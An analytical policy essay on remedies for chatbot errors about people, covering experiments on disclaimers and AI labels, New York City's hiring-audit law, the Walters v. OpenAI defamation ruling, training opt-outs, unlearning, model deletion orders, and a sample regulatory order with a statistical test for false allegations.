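A warning can reduce reliance on a chatbot without improving users' judgement. Suppose users follow 60% of its good advice and 30% of its bad advice, and a warning cuts these rates to 40% and 20%. Users then make fewer mistakes from following bad advice, but they also lose much of the benefit of the good advice. They are no better at telling the two apart, because they are still twice as likely to follow good advice as bad.

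Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured this ratio. They asked 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was wrong. After every piece of advice, one group of 100 saw a sentence reminding them to verify it, since the chatbot might not know their full context.

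On the logic questions, the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, with people following good advice more often and bad advice less often than the control group. Neither of the more elaborate methods, highlighting the words the model was least certain of or withholding its final answer, significantly improved it. On the jars, the disclaimer made people shift their estimates less towards the chatbot's, but it did not make them better at judging when to shift.

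This is the best experimental support for a warning like DeepSeek's, which also tells users to verify answers. But even on the logic questions, the disclaimer group did not get significantly more answers right than the control group. Across all groups, people answered 46.1% of questions correctly after seeing the chatbot's advice. They would have answered 62.1% correctly if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the chatbot had it.

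The study's conditions also made the warning more likely to work. Participants had already worked on each problem themselves, and they could check the chatbot's reasoning against the question on the screen. Someone who asks a chatbot about a stranger's past can do neither. Each participant saw the message only four times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer.

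### Labels on AI-written arguments

Labelling a text as AI-generated identifies its source without suggesting that the text is wrong. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o-generated message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about its author.

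The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The change in support among people who saw the AI label differed by only 0.11 points from the change among people who saw no label, with a margin of error from about 2 points less persuasion to 2 points more. This was not because people failed to notice or understand the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

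The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, so readers had no obvious reason to reject an argument just because a machine wrote it, and it would be unfair to fault their judgement. But the result matters for authorities that hope a label will make AI-written messages less persuasive.

### Warnings on deepfake videos

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a much stronger notice, which told viewers that the video they were about to see was fake. In their second experiment, with 275 people, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some participants saw a deepfake, in which software had swapped the actor's face, and others saw an ordinary recording of the same script. Before it, they saw no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that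 this video was one. (For the ordinary recording, the specific warning was untrue.)

The table shows the share of participants who thought the official guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

Among people who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise, the figure was 10.4%. The specific warning therefore reduced the deepfake's influence substantially but left much of it in place. The general warning made people less sure of the official's guilt in both versions, without making them more likely to think the video was fake. Overall, the effect of warnings did not differ reliably between the deepfake and the recording. This looks more like general distrust than better detection, which is why Clark and Lewandowsky advise against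 general deepfake warnings.

Many participants who believed the warning were still influenced by the video. In the first experiment, with 175 people, 52 saw the specific warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on its content to conclude that the official was guilty. A third experiment, with 223 people and a different story, produced a similar result.

These participants may have been less irrational than they seem, because everything about the official was fictional and some may have taken the confession as part of the story they had been asked to judge. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a further set of experiments on fake accusations, information that discredited the apparent witness did not make the warning more effective.

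### Checking, and what the experiments leave open

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study they cite, medical students received ChatGPT's standard warning while working on diagnoses, but the warning made no significant difference to whether the students took the chatbot's advice.

Two other measures look more promising. Links to sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Explanations, by contrast, can make people rely more on an answer whether or not it is right. An authority that wants users to verify answers would probably achieve more by requiring source links than by requiring a larger disclaimer banner. Canada's privacy regulators recommended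 such links for answers about people.

No study in the review compared the same warning across topics of different risk, so it is unknown whether DeepSeek's extra notice on sensitive topics directs users' attention well. The notice marks questions on which an error would be serious, which are not necessarily those on which DeepSeek makes the most errors.

None of the experiments described here compared users' behaviour before and after a regulator-imposed disclaimer appeared in a working product. They also lasted minutes, whereas people see the same banner for months. A before-and-after study would need records of how often users opened a source, asked again or changed a decision, preferably with a comparison group in a country that kept the old interface. DeepSeek and Mistral could have collected such data when they introduced their Italian warnings.

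Reminders that a companion chatbot is not human are meant to affect users' attachment and the time they spend in conversation, and none of these experiments measured either. Testing whether users believe the reminder would not show whether it works, because a lonely user may already know that Replika is software and still be attached to it.

### New York City's hiring law

Disclosure can also change what companies do, if the prospect of publishing a bad result makes them fix the system first. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, relies on this idea. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must have each tool tested for bias every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. Although the law imposes a general duty rather than a remedy in a particular case, it provides rare evidence of how companies respond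 when they must disclose a problem but don't have to correct it.

The audits compare groups by race and sex. If a tool advances 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Under Local Law 144, an employer may publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool, as Xiao and colleagues point out, although other discrimination laws still apply.

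For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. A missing document does not prove a violation, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for instance by counting for more than any other criterion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies, and two employers using identical software can have different duties. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

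Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while an unfavourable audit could be used as evidence in a discrimination claim that costs far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. The students' smaller collection had looked better, with 96% of ratios above 0.8, but the findings are compatible because a single audit contains many ratios. Both collections may be too favourable, since employers with poor results could have kept them private.

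The audits reveal little about whether any tool improved. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and the reports often lacked a version number or other information that would show whether the software had changed. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. A few audits did not use real applicants, and in at least one, the auditor generated the scores with a random number function.

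Enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. When Gerchick and colleagues wrote, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

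Some employers stopped using automated hiring tools in response to the law, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no comparable audit covers the human recruiters who took over. There is no good evidence that the law made an employer or software vendor correct a biased tool, but the published audits are too patchy to rule it out.

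### Does a disclaimer protect the company?

A warning could even weaken a company's incentive to fix its system, if it reduces the company's liability for false answers. The leading case resembles Morell's. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, it produced a fictitious summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court dismissed the claim without a trial.

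The first of the court's three independent reasons was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact (Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) quotes part of the passage). On this point, the court considered the disclaimers together with Riehl's admission that he had not believed the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

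The second reason was that Walters could not prove fault. OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn, had argued that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations and took great care to warn users about the rest, so it was not even negligent. The third reason was that Walters could not recover damages.

OpenAI's warnings therefore helped on two of the three grounds, but the case doesn't establish that a warning would be enough alone. Riehl's response to the output was unusually favourable to OpenAI. If the owner in Bolzano believed the claim about Morell and refused to hire her, the first argument would be harder to make and she could show a loss. The decision also comes from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. The law professor Eric Goldman considers the case too weak to yield more than limited lessons (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, 2025). He adds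 that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind are moot.

AEI (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that the ruling encourages companies both to warn users and to work on reducing errors. This is only partly convincing. Work on errors helps a company show that it was not negligent, but the three grounds are independent. A developer that expects to win on the first ground because of its warnings has less to gain in court from making the model more accurate. It still has commercial reasons to do so, since customers prefer an accurate chatbot.

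The ruling is also in tension with the experiments. The test in defamation law is what a reasonable reader would conclude, and a court can assume that such a reader heeds a warning. But in Spearing and colleagues' study, many readers who saw the same kind of warning were as persuaded as those who saw none. A disclaimer can therefore reduce a company's legal risk more than it reduces the harm.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information its website chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the site. It also rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues, who discuss the case, mention no warning in the chat itself, so it is not a direct test of an explicit disclaimer. The airline was also speaking to its own customer about its own service, whereas OpenAI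 had made no promise to Walters.

Courts in several jurisdictions have also sanctioned lawyers who filed documents containing citations invented by AI, treating the error as the lawyer's failure to check. According to the AEI commentary, Walters would probably have had a better chance against a newspaper that printed the false claim. Together with *Walters*, these cases shift responsibility from the developer to the person who repeats the answer. That gives lawyers and journalists a strong reason to verify a chatbot's answers, but an employer who quietly rejects an applicant over one is much less likely to be found out.

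## Do opt-outs and deletion orders change the model?

An opt-out only affects later training, so it doesn't change a model that already exists. A deletion order destroys the model, but the company can train another one that makes the same mistakes. Output filters, unlearning and retraining can change what a chatbot says about a person, but outsiders find it hard to check how thorough the change is.

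### Why an opt-out leaves the present model alone

To build a model, a developer collects a dataset, runs it through the model while repeatedly adjusting the weights, and saves the final weights in a file that the chatbot runs on. When somebody opts out, the developer records the choice and leaves that person's data out of the next dataset. This doesn't change the saved file, so the chatbot answers questions about that person as it did before.

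Suppose 200 documents in a chatbot's training data mention Ida Morell, the bookkeeper whom it falsely calls a convicted fraudster. She wrote 20 of them herself, as posts on a social network. Journalists and strangers wrote the other 180, including 120 about the fraud trial at which she testified. If Morell opts out on the social network, the developer removes at most 20 documents from the next training run, and the present model does not change.

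The opt-out could even work against her, because it raises the share of documents mentioning her that are about the trial from 60% (120 of 200) to 67% (120 of 180). These counts can't predict the next model's output, but the error came from pages she cannot withdraw.

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that copyright owners cannot opt out every copy of a work on the internet or opt out of every AI system, and that an opt-out is ineffective once a model has been trained on the work.

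Orders from authorities sometimes also restrict only future training. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's Alexa voice recordings, which it used to train speech recognition. The settlement barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to build or improve models, but let it keep the models it already had (Wilf-Townsend, *The Deletion Remedy*, 2025).

### Who uses opt-outs

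Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. Most were unaware that companies could train models on their data and that they could opt out.

Awareness may have grown since then, but use of training opt-outs still looks low. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) surveyed 354 American adults who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Each participant read descriptions of four of nine privacy controls. Among those shown the training opt-out, 14% said they had used one in such conversations, compared with 46% for deleting a conversation. Many were confused about what training is. One person did not know whether training would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's.

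The wording of the choice also matters. In a small study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), four participants opted out of training and five kept the default of sharing. One of the five had intended to opt out but changed their mind after reading a description consistent with ChatGPT's own.

Some companies make opting out harder than others. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of developers' privacy policies, OpenAI and Microsoft offered ways to opt out of training on chats, while Google and Meta gave no clear way to do so. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train on users' chats unless they opted out. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects complaints from social media. In one, a user said a platform demanded screenshots proving that its AI models held their personal information. Another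 said their privacy settings kept reverting after app updates. These complaints suggest that such obstacles exist, but don't show how common they are.

### Defaults on websites

Website owners can opt out with a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that *crawlers*, the programs that collect web pages, should not visit. EU copyright law allows text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use "by machine-readable means", and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations.

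*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million websites in five countries in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in Czechia. These figures are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that seldom includes sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list for Slovakia. Popular sites opted out far more often. The rate was 31.3% among the 131 German sites in the study that rank in the world's top 10,000.

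How many sites opt out depends largely on their web platform's default setting. Between 60% and 95% of sites carry the opt-out when the platform switches it on for them, compared with at most 2.1% when owners have to do it themselves. Shoptet, an e-commerce platform, accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs because it preselects the setting for its shops. Without that default, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

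Lawenda studied site owners, many of whom run small shops, and chatbot users may behave differently. Still, a gap this wide suggests that an order to offer an opt-out will affect few people's data, however clear the form, while an order to leave training off by default could affect most people's. Quebec's privacy regulator recommended that ChatGPT leave training off by default.

### Do developers honour opt-outs?

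A crawler can ignore robots.txt and take a page anyway. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test in which crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed its instructions. But the paper also describes how a page's text can reach training data even when crawlers comply. If a user asks ChatGPT about a web page and the chatbot fetches it, the text may end up in training data as part of the conversation.

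*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots complied less with stricter instructions, which ranged from a request to crawl slowly to a ban on the whole site. AI assistants and AI search crawlers complied comparatively well. Operators' public statements were a poor guide to compliance. Some bots mostly followed robots.txt even though their operators had said they would ignore it, and at least one often violated it despite its operator's promise to respect it.

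A crawler that complies with opt-outs still follows only the instructions addressed to it. Lawenda found that 20% to 42% of the sites blocking AI crawlers by name, depending on the country, named only one company's crawlers. Between 47% and 82% didn't block Common Crawl's crawler, although Common Crawl's archive is the main source of web data for training AI models. A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawlers may therefore still supply its articles to OpenAI's competitors, or to anyone who downloads the archive.

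Website owners can at least read their server logs to see which crawlers came and what they took. Chatbot users cannot see which of their conversations the company puts into a training set, because those conversations are already on the company's servers.

### Five ways to act on an existing model

The table compares the remedies that go further than an opt-out.

| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain | Main cost | What an outsider can check |
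|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Answers that the filter recognises | The association in the weights | Cheap, but blocks some true answers | Whether the answer appears in response to test questions |
| Unlearning | Some of the model's ability to state the targeted facts | Traces that other questions bring out | Damage to related knowledge | Results on chosen tests, which do not prove removal |
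| Retraining without the data | The influence of the excluded documents | The same claims from other documents; new errors | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars for a large model | The new model's answers; the dataset, if the company gives access |
| Retirement | Public access to the model | Stored weights and data; models built from them | Lost sales, if no newer model is ready | Whether the company still offers the model |
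| Deletion | The company's own copies of the weights | Copies held by others; the method that caused the harm | The whole value of the model | Usually only a sworn statement |

### Filters and name blocks

OpenAI told Canada's regulators that "untraining" a model is not currently feasible. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, when people ask OpenAI to delete their personal information, the company uses its blocklist and filters the details out of future training runs. It also uses the blocklist for errors it cannot correct.

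This would help Morell more than an ordinary opt-out. The block would affect the existing chatbot she is complaining about, and the training filter could cover pages that other people wrote. But if a surgeon in Graz is also called Ida Morell, OpenAI may refuse the request because it cannot tell whose information it is. If it blocked the name anyway, the surgeon's patients could no longer get answers about her from ChatGPT.

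Blocking everything about a person is especially harmful when the public has a legitimate interest in them. OpenAI has therefore developed a narrower filter for public figures that blocks only specific personal details.

A similar filter for Morell would have to block the false claim that a court convicted her but allow the true one that she testified. This is difficult because the true sentence "Ida Morell testified at the trial of her employer, whom the court convicted of fraud" contains her name, the conviction and the fraud, just as the false one does. A filter that matches that combination of words would block both sentences. One based on meaning would distinguish them more often, but would sometimes make mistakes.

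Wilf-Townsend, drawing on work by the law professor Paul Ohm, expects filters and further training to block the most common routes to an unwanted answer but still let it through occasionally, especially when a user is determined to get it. He concludes that courts may need standards that allow for imperfect compliance. Filters have a practical advantage for enforcement because an official can test one by putting a few hundred questions to the public product, without seeing the model's weights.

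### What unlearning achieves

Unlearning usually starts with two collections of text or questions. The *forget set* contains what the model should no longer produce, and the *retain set* contains what it should still be able to do. The developer changes the model so that it does badly on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set. This costs far less than training a new model.

Researchers use standard tests to measure how well unlearning works. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three. In TOFU, a model memorises questions about invented authors and then has to forget them. MUSE uses Harry Potter books and news articles, and scores the model on six criteria. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

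TOFU comes closest to Morell's problem, but it is easier because it uses fictitious writers, so all the model's information about them comes from the material it memorised for the test. Facts about Morell are spread over 200 documents, some of which also concern her employer, the court and the other witnesses.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the usual tests make unlearning look better than it is, because they miss two kinds of failure. In *under-forgetting*, a fact resurfaces when someone words the question differently or asks indirectly. A chatbot might decline to say whether Morell was convicted, yet list her among the fraudsters when asked about crime in the Austrian building trade. In *over-forgetting*, the model loses knowledge unrelated to the target.

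*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* also introduces JensUn++, a method that achieved the best balance between forgetting and retaining on three language models, whether it removed the facts all at once or in several rounds. Even this method may leave some of the facts in place.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) explains how unlearning can do serious damage that goes unnoticed. WMDP uses MMLU, a broad exam, to check what a model has retained, but only a small fraction of the questions are close to the forgotten subject. Suppose such an exam has 10,000 questions, including 200 on harmless microbiology, and unlearning cuts the model's score on those 200 from 80% to 40%. The model loses 80 correct answers, which lowers its overall score by only 0.8 percentage points.

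It is also doubtful whether unlearning removes facts from a model. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* notes that researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge. In those cases, the method had made the facts harder to reach without erasing them. This may still protect a private person well, since a typical employer asks one or two plain questions. It protects her much less from somebody deliberately looking for her data.

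A chatbot can also search documents, store memories and use other tools outside its model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on such systems in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* and conclude that testing the model is not enough to establish removal across those other parts or after later updates. Even if a developer removed all information about Morell from its model, the chatbot could still find the newspaper reports through web search and misinterpret them.

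Another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), finds that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. OpenAI's answer to the Canadian regulators is therefore fair if "untraining" means guaranteed removal, which nobody has demonstrated for a large model. It would be too pessimistic if the request were for fewer false statements about a particular person, since OpenAI itself sometimes trains a model further to correct such an error.

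### Retraining and retirement

Training a new model without the disputed data is the cleanest way to remove the data's influence. Penn Engineering's interview *Model Disgorgement* describes retraining as "kind of a gold standard" but infeasible for very large networks. A single training run for the largest models can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. Achille, Kearns and colleagues warned in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) that developers could not easily fix defects in the data by retraining.

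The cost of retraining depends heavily on its timing and the model's size. An order to retrain a leading chatbot's model next week would force the developer to pay for an unplanned training run. If the order instead required leaving the data out of the next scheduled run, the developer would pay little beyond the cost of finding and removing the documents, but the old model would stay in use until then. A company with a small, specialised model, such as one that recognises faces in a photo app, may be able to retrain immediately for much less.

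The documents are also hard to find. A search for "Ida Morell" would miss a report that calls her "the firm's bookkeeper" and would return pages about the surgeon in Graz. Even if the developer removed all 200 documents, somebody would still have to test the replacement model.

A company can retire a model from public use without deleting its weights or data. OpenAI has retired the two models that the Canadian regulators investigated, but it keeps old datasets as what it calls a historical benchmark for scientific integrity. Its commitments to the regulators do not include erasing the retired models' weights.

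### What a deletion order can reach

Model weights are a file, and anyone with access can copy them. An authority can easily confirm that a product has stopped working, but it cannot tell from the product whether a copy of the weights survives in a backup or on an engineer's computer. Sworn statements like those the FTC required from Everalbum provide some assurance, especially as former employees may reveal a false one, but they are still the company's own account.

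Some copies are beyond the company's control. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. Wilf-Townsend observes that an order for Meta to delete one of them would not bind the people who hold millions of copies, or the tens of thousands of developers who have built software with it. The company that broke the law would lose the model, but most of the harm would remain. He does not think this always counts against an order, because a company should not be able to avoid deletion by distributing its model widely.

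The law professor Perez describes a related problem with AI agents. Because they run across several companies' systems, stopping an agent's activity in one system may leave it running in others.

A deleted model can also influence later ones, because a company could use it to generate or label their training data before destroying it. The FTC's usual wording covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawful data. The agency could argue that this includes a model trained on the first model's output, but it would have to discover the connection first. The order against Ring also excuses the company from deleting a model where deletion is "technically infeasible".

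### Is deletion proportionate?

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, since any amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting the whole model. He accepts that the orders so far were arguably reasonable, because Everalbum and Cambridge Analytica had built specialised tools that seem to have owed much of their value to wrongly obtained data.

He expects the rule to produce absurd results for large language models. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A 500-word blog post is about 670 tokens, or roughly one part in 20 billion. Yet if OpenAI had used the post unlawfully, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4. Anyone with a small claim could use that threat to extract a large settlement.

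To avoid this, he proposes that a court first roughly estimate the model's value and how much of it comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is usually appropriate. If not, the court should consider whether the company knowingly broke the law, whether keeping the model would do more harm than destroying it, and whether a filter, further training or unlearning would be enough.

He compares the problem to a building that stands slightly over a neighbour's boundary. Courts often let the owner pay for the strip of land instead of demolishing the building, provided the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the owner did not know about it. They are much less forgiving of somebody who built there deliberately.

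Under this test, Morell would almost certainly not get the model deleted. The 200 documents about her add almost nothing to its value, and a filter would be a far less drastic remedy. Her case would be stronger if the developer had ignored her complaints for years and no filter worked.

A language model's training data consists largely of contributions that are each negligible, so a court applying this test to them one at a time might never find enough to justify deletion, even if the developer had taken most of them unlawfully. Wilf-Townsend recognises this problem and suggests that people with small claims sue together so that the court can consider their combined interests.

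Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed his article for Jotwell in 2025, raises another objection. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation or on the company's gain. Much of that advantage disappears if a court must first calculate how much value came from the unlawful data. The calculation should be easy for a blog post or for a model trained almost entirely on stolen photographs. It becomes difficult when, for example, a company further trains a general model on a small set of unlawfully obtained medical records that makes it useful to hospitals.

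### Does deletion fit the harm?

Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, which Kaminski reviews alongside Wilf-Townsend's article, argues that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies. Some orders respond to how a company obtained its training data and aim to take away what it gained. Others respond to the harm a system does in use and resemble a product recall. A recall depends on whether the product has a dangerous defect, not on whether the manufacturer behaved badly.

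The Rite Aid case shows how a deletion order could leave a harmful model in place. The order required the company to delete its photos of customers and any models "derived in whole or in part" from them. If a supplier had trained the face recognition software on other people's photos, this requirement would not cover the software, even though it produced the false matches that harmed customers. The order also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, which dealt with the harm much more directly.

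Lee also points out that many companies may depend on one model. Suppose a data broker unlawfully collects patients' messages and sells them to a developer, which trains a model on them. A hospital then uses the model to translate leaflets. Deleting the model would deprive the hospital of its translations and the developer of its investment, but the broker would keep its fee. Lee accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great, but thinks it often will not be.

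Recalls, as Lee describes them, range from warning labels and minor repairs to ending production and refunding buyers. This range suits a defective chatbot better than a choice between keeping the whole model and destroying it, although the mildest step, a warning label, amounts to a disclaimer.

Morell's complaint belongs with the recalls because she objects to the chatbot's output about her, whatever the source of its data. Suppose a court ordered the developer to destroy the model because the developer had copied the newspaper reports unlawfully. The developer could comply fully, then buy a licence for the same reports and train a new model. If the new model's output also described her as a convicted fraudster, she would have to complain again.

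## What would an order that binds behaviour contain?

An order that binds behaviour would describe the harmful output, limit how often it may occur, and require an independent tester to check each new model against that limit. The company could choose how to fix the system, but it would know in advance what the fix had to achieve and what would happen if it failed.

No published order against a chatbot does all of this. Suppose an authority finds that a developer's chatbot keeps linking people to crimes they had nothing to do with. One of them is Ida Morell, who only testified at her employer's fraud trial. The authority could rely on a power such as Article 58(2)(d) of the GDPR, which lets it specify how and by when a company must comply, and write an order like this one:

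| Clause | Sample term |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The chatbot must not attribute a crime to a private individual unless a reliable published source supports the statement |
| Systems covered | Every model, filter and search function that the company uses to answer people in the country, including successors and versions it supplies to other firms |
| Limit | At most 3 false allegations in 773 relevant answers, and correct answers to at least 90% of a set of control questions |
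| Test population | People who appear in press reports of trials as witnesses, victims, lawyers or journalists |
| Tester | An organisation that the authority chooses and the company pays |
| Access | Ordinary accounts for the tester, early access to new models, and confidential records of filters and internal tests |
| Retesting | Before and after the release of each new model or major change to the filter or search function, and every three months |
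| Deadline | 90 days to pass the first test; 72 hours to block a false allegation once the person concerned reports it |
| Fallback | The chatbot stops answering questions about named private individuals until it passes |
| End of supervision | Eight quarterly passes in a row, covering at least two new models |

### What the order forbids

The first clause has to describe an output clearly enough that someone unfamiliar with the case could recognise it in a transcript. If the clause only required the system to be "accurate", the two sides would argue about what that meant after every complaint. The authority would also exempt fiction and replies that only repeat the user's allegations.

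Exact wording matters because a company can follow an order's text and still defeat its purpose. Perez gives the example of *Epic v. Apple*, in which a US court required Apple to allow links from apps to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, restricted where the links could appear, and added a warning screen that the court found Apple had designed to deter users. The court held the company in contempt. An appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for conduct that violates the "spirit" of an injunction but that the injunction doesn't mention. If the Court decides it can't, authorities will have to write orders that anticipate more of the ways around them.

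The order also needs to define carefully which systems it covers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, a US court blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling. The government withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court found no contempt, because the injunction covered only the first ban. Similarly, if an order named only the chatbot's current model, the developer could replace it with another that makes the same mistakes without violating the order.

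The order's territorial reach is harder to settle. Canada's Supreme Court has upheld a worldwide order requiring Google to remove search results, while the EU's Court of Justice has declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. The sample order takes the narrower approach, so an employer abroad might still get the false answer about Morell.

In the United States, the company could also object that the order restricts its speech. *Censorship Through Lawfare*, from the Foundation for Freedom Online, makes a broader version of this objection against the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which wants courts to order design changes to platforms and chatbots. But *Courts Find Platforms Addictive and Dangerous by Design*, from Tech Policy Press, reports that a California district court refused to block a state law on children's social media addiction when Meta, Google and TikTok challenged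 it under the First Amendment. That ruling was preliminary and concerned social media, so it doesn't settle how far a court may regulate a chatbot's answers.

The sample clause is easier to defend than an order to be objective or balanced, because it covers only false statements of fact about crimes and applies regardless of anyone's politics. Still, US courts have traditionally hesitated to ban even defamatory statements in advance. An American authority might have to settle for a narrower order that bars the chatbot from repeating statements a court has already found false.

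### How many questions are enough?

No developer can yet eliminate false answers, so the authority needs a limit above zero and a test of whether the chatbot stays below it.

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that the chatbot makes false criminal allegations in under 1% of relevant answers. A relevant answer is any reply, including a refusal, to a test question about a person in the test population. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* answers in a row without a false allegation would be 0.99^*n*. This is just over 5% for 298 answers and just under 5% for 299, so the tester needs 299 independent trials without a false allegation.

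That test is hard on good systems. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the limit, has about a one in four chance of making at least one false allegation in 299 answers. Allowing a few failures makes the test fairer but requires more questions. If the order allows *k* failures, the tester needs the smallest *n* for which

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) × 0.01^*i* × 0.99^(*n* − *i*) ≤ 0.05

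The left-hand side is the chance that a chatbot with a true rate of 1% makes *k* or fewer false allegations in *n* answers. C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* answers are false.

| False allegations allowed | Questions needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
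| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |
| 5 | 1,049 | Over 99% | 57% |

The sample order allows three failures in 773 answers because the company has to pass repeatedly. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass eight shorter, zero-failure tests in a row only 9% of the time, compared with 94% for eight of the 773-answer tests. The extra questions add little work by comparison, since a person spending five minutes per answer could check all 773 in about 64 hours.

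Even the longer test would fail a chatbot whose rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, more often than not, so the company has to aim well below the limit. That burden is reasonable for a company that has already broken the law and wants to show that it has repaired its product. A failed test would be a less reasonable basis for a fine, because the authority should first have good evidence that the rate is above 1%, which requires a different calculation.

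A bad system can also pass by luck. A chatbot at exactly 1% passes about one test in twenty, so it would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The authority could require two passes in a row after any failure, which would cut the chance of a lucky pass to about one in 400 for each pair of tests.

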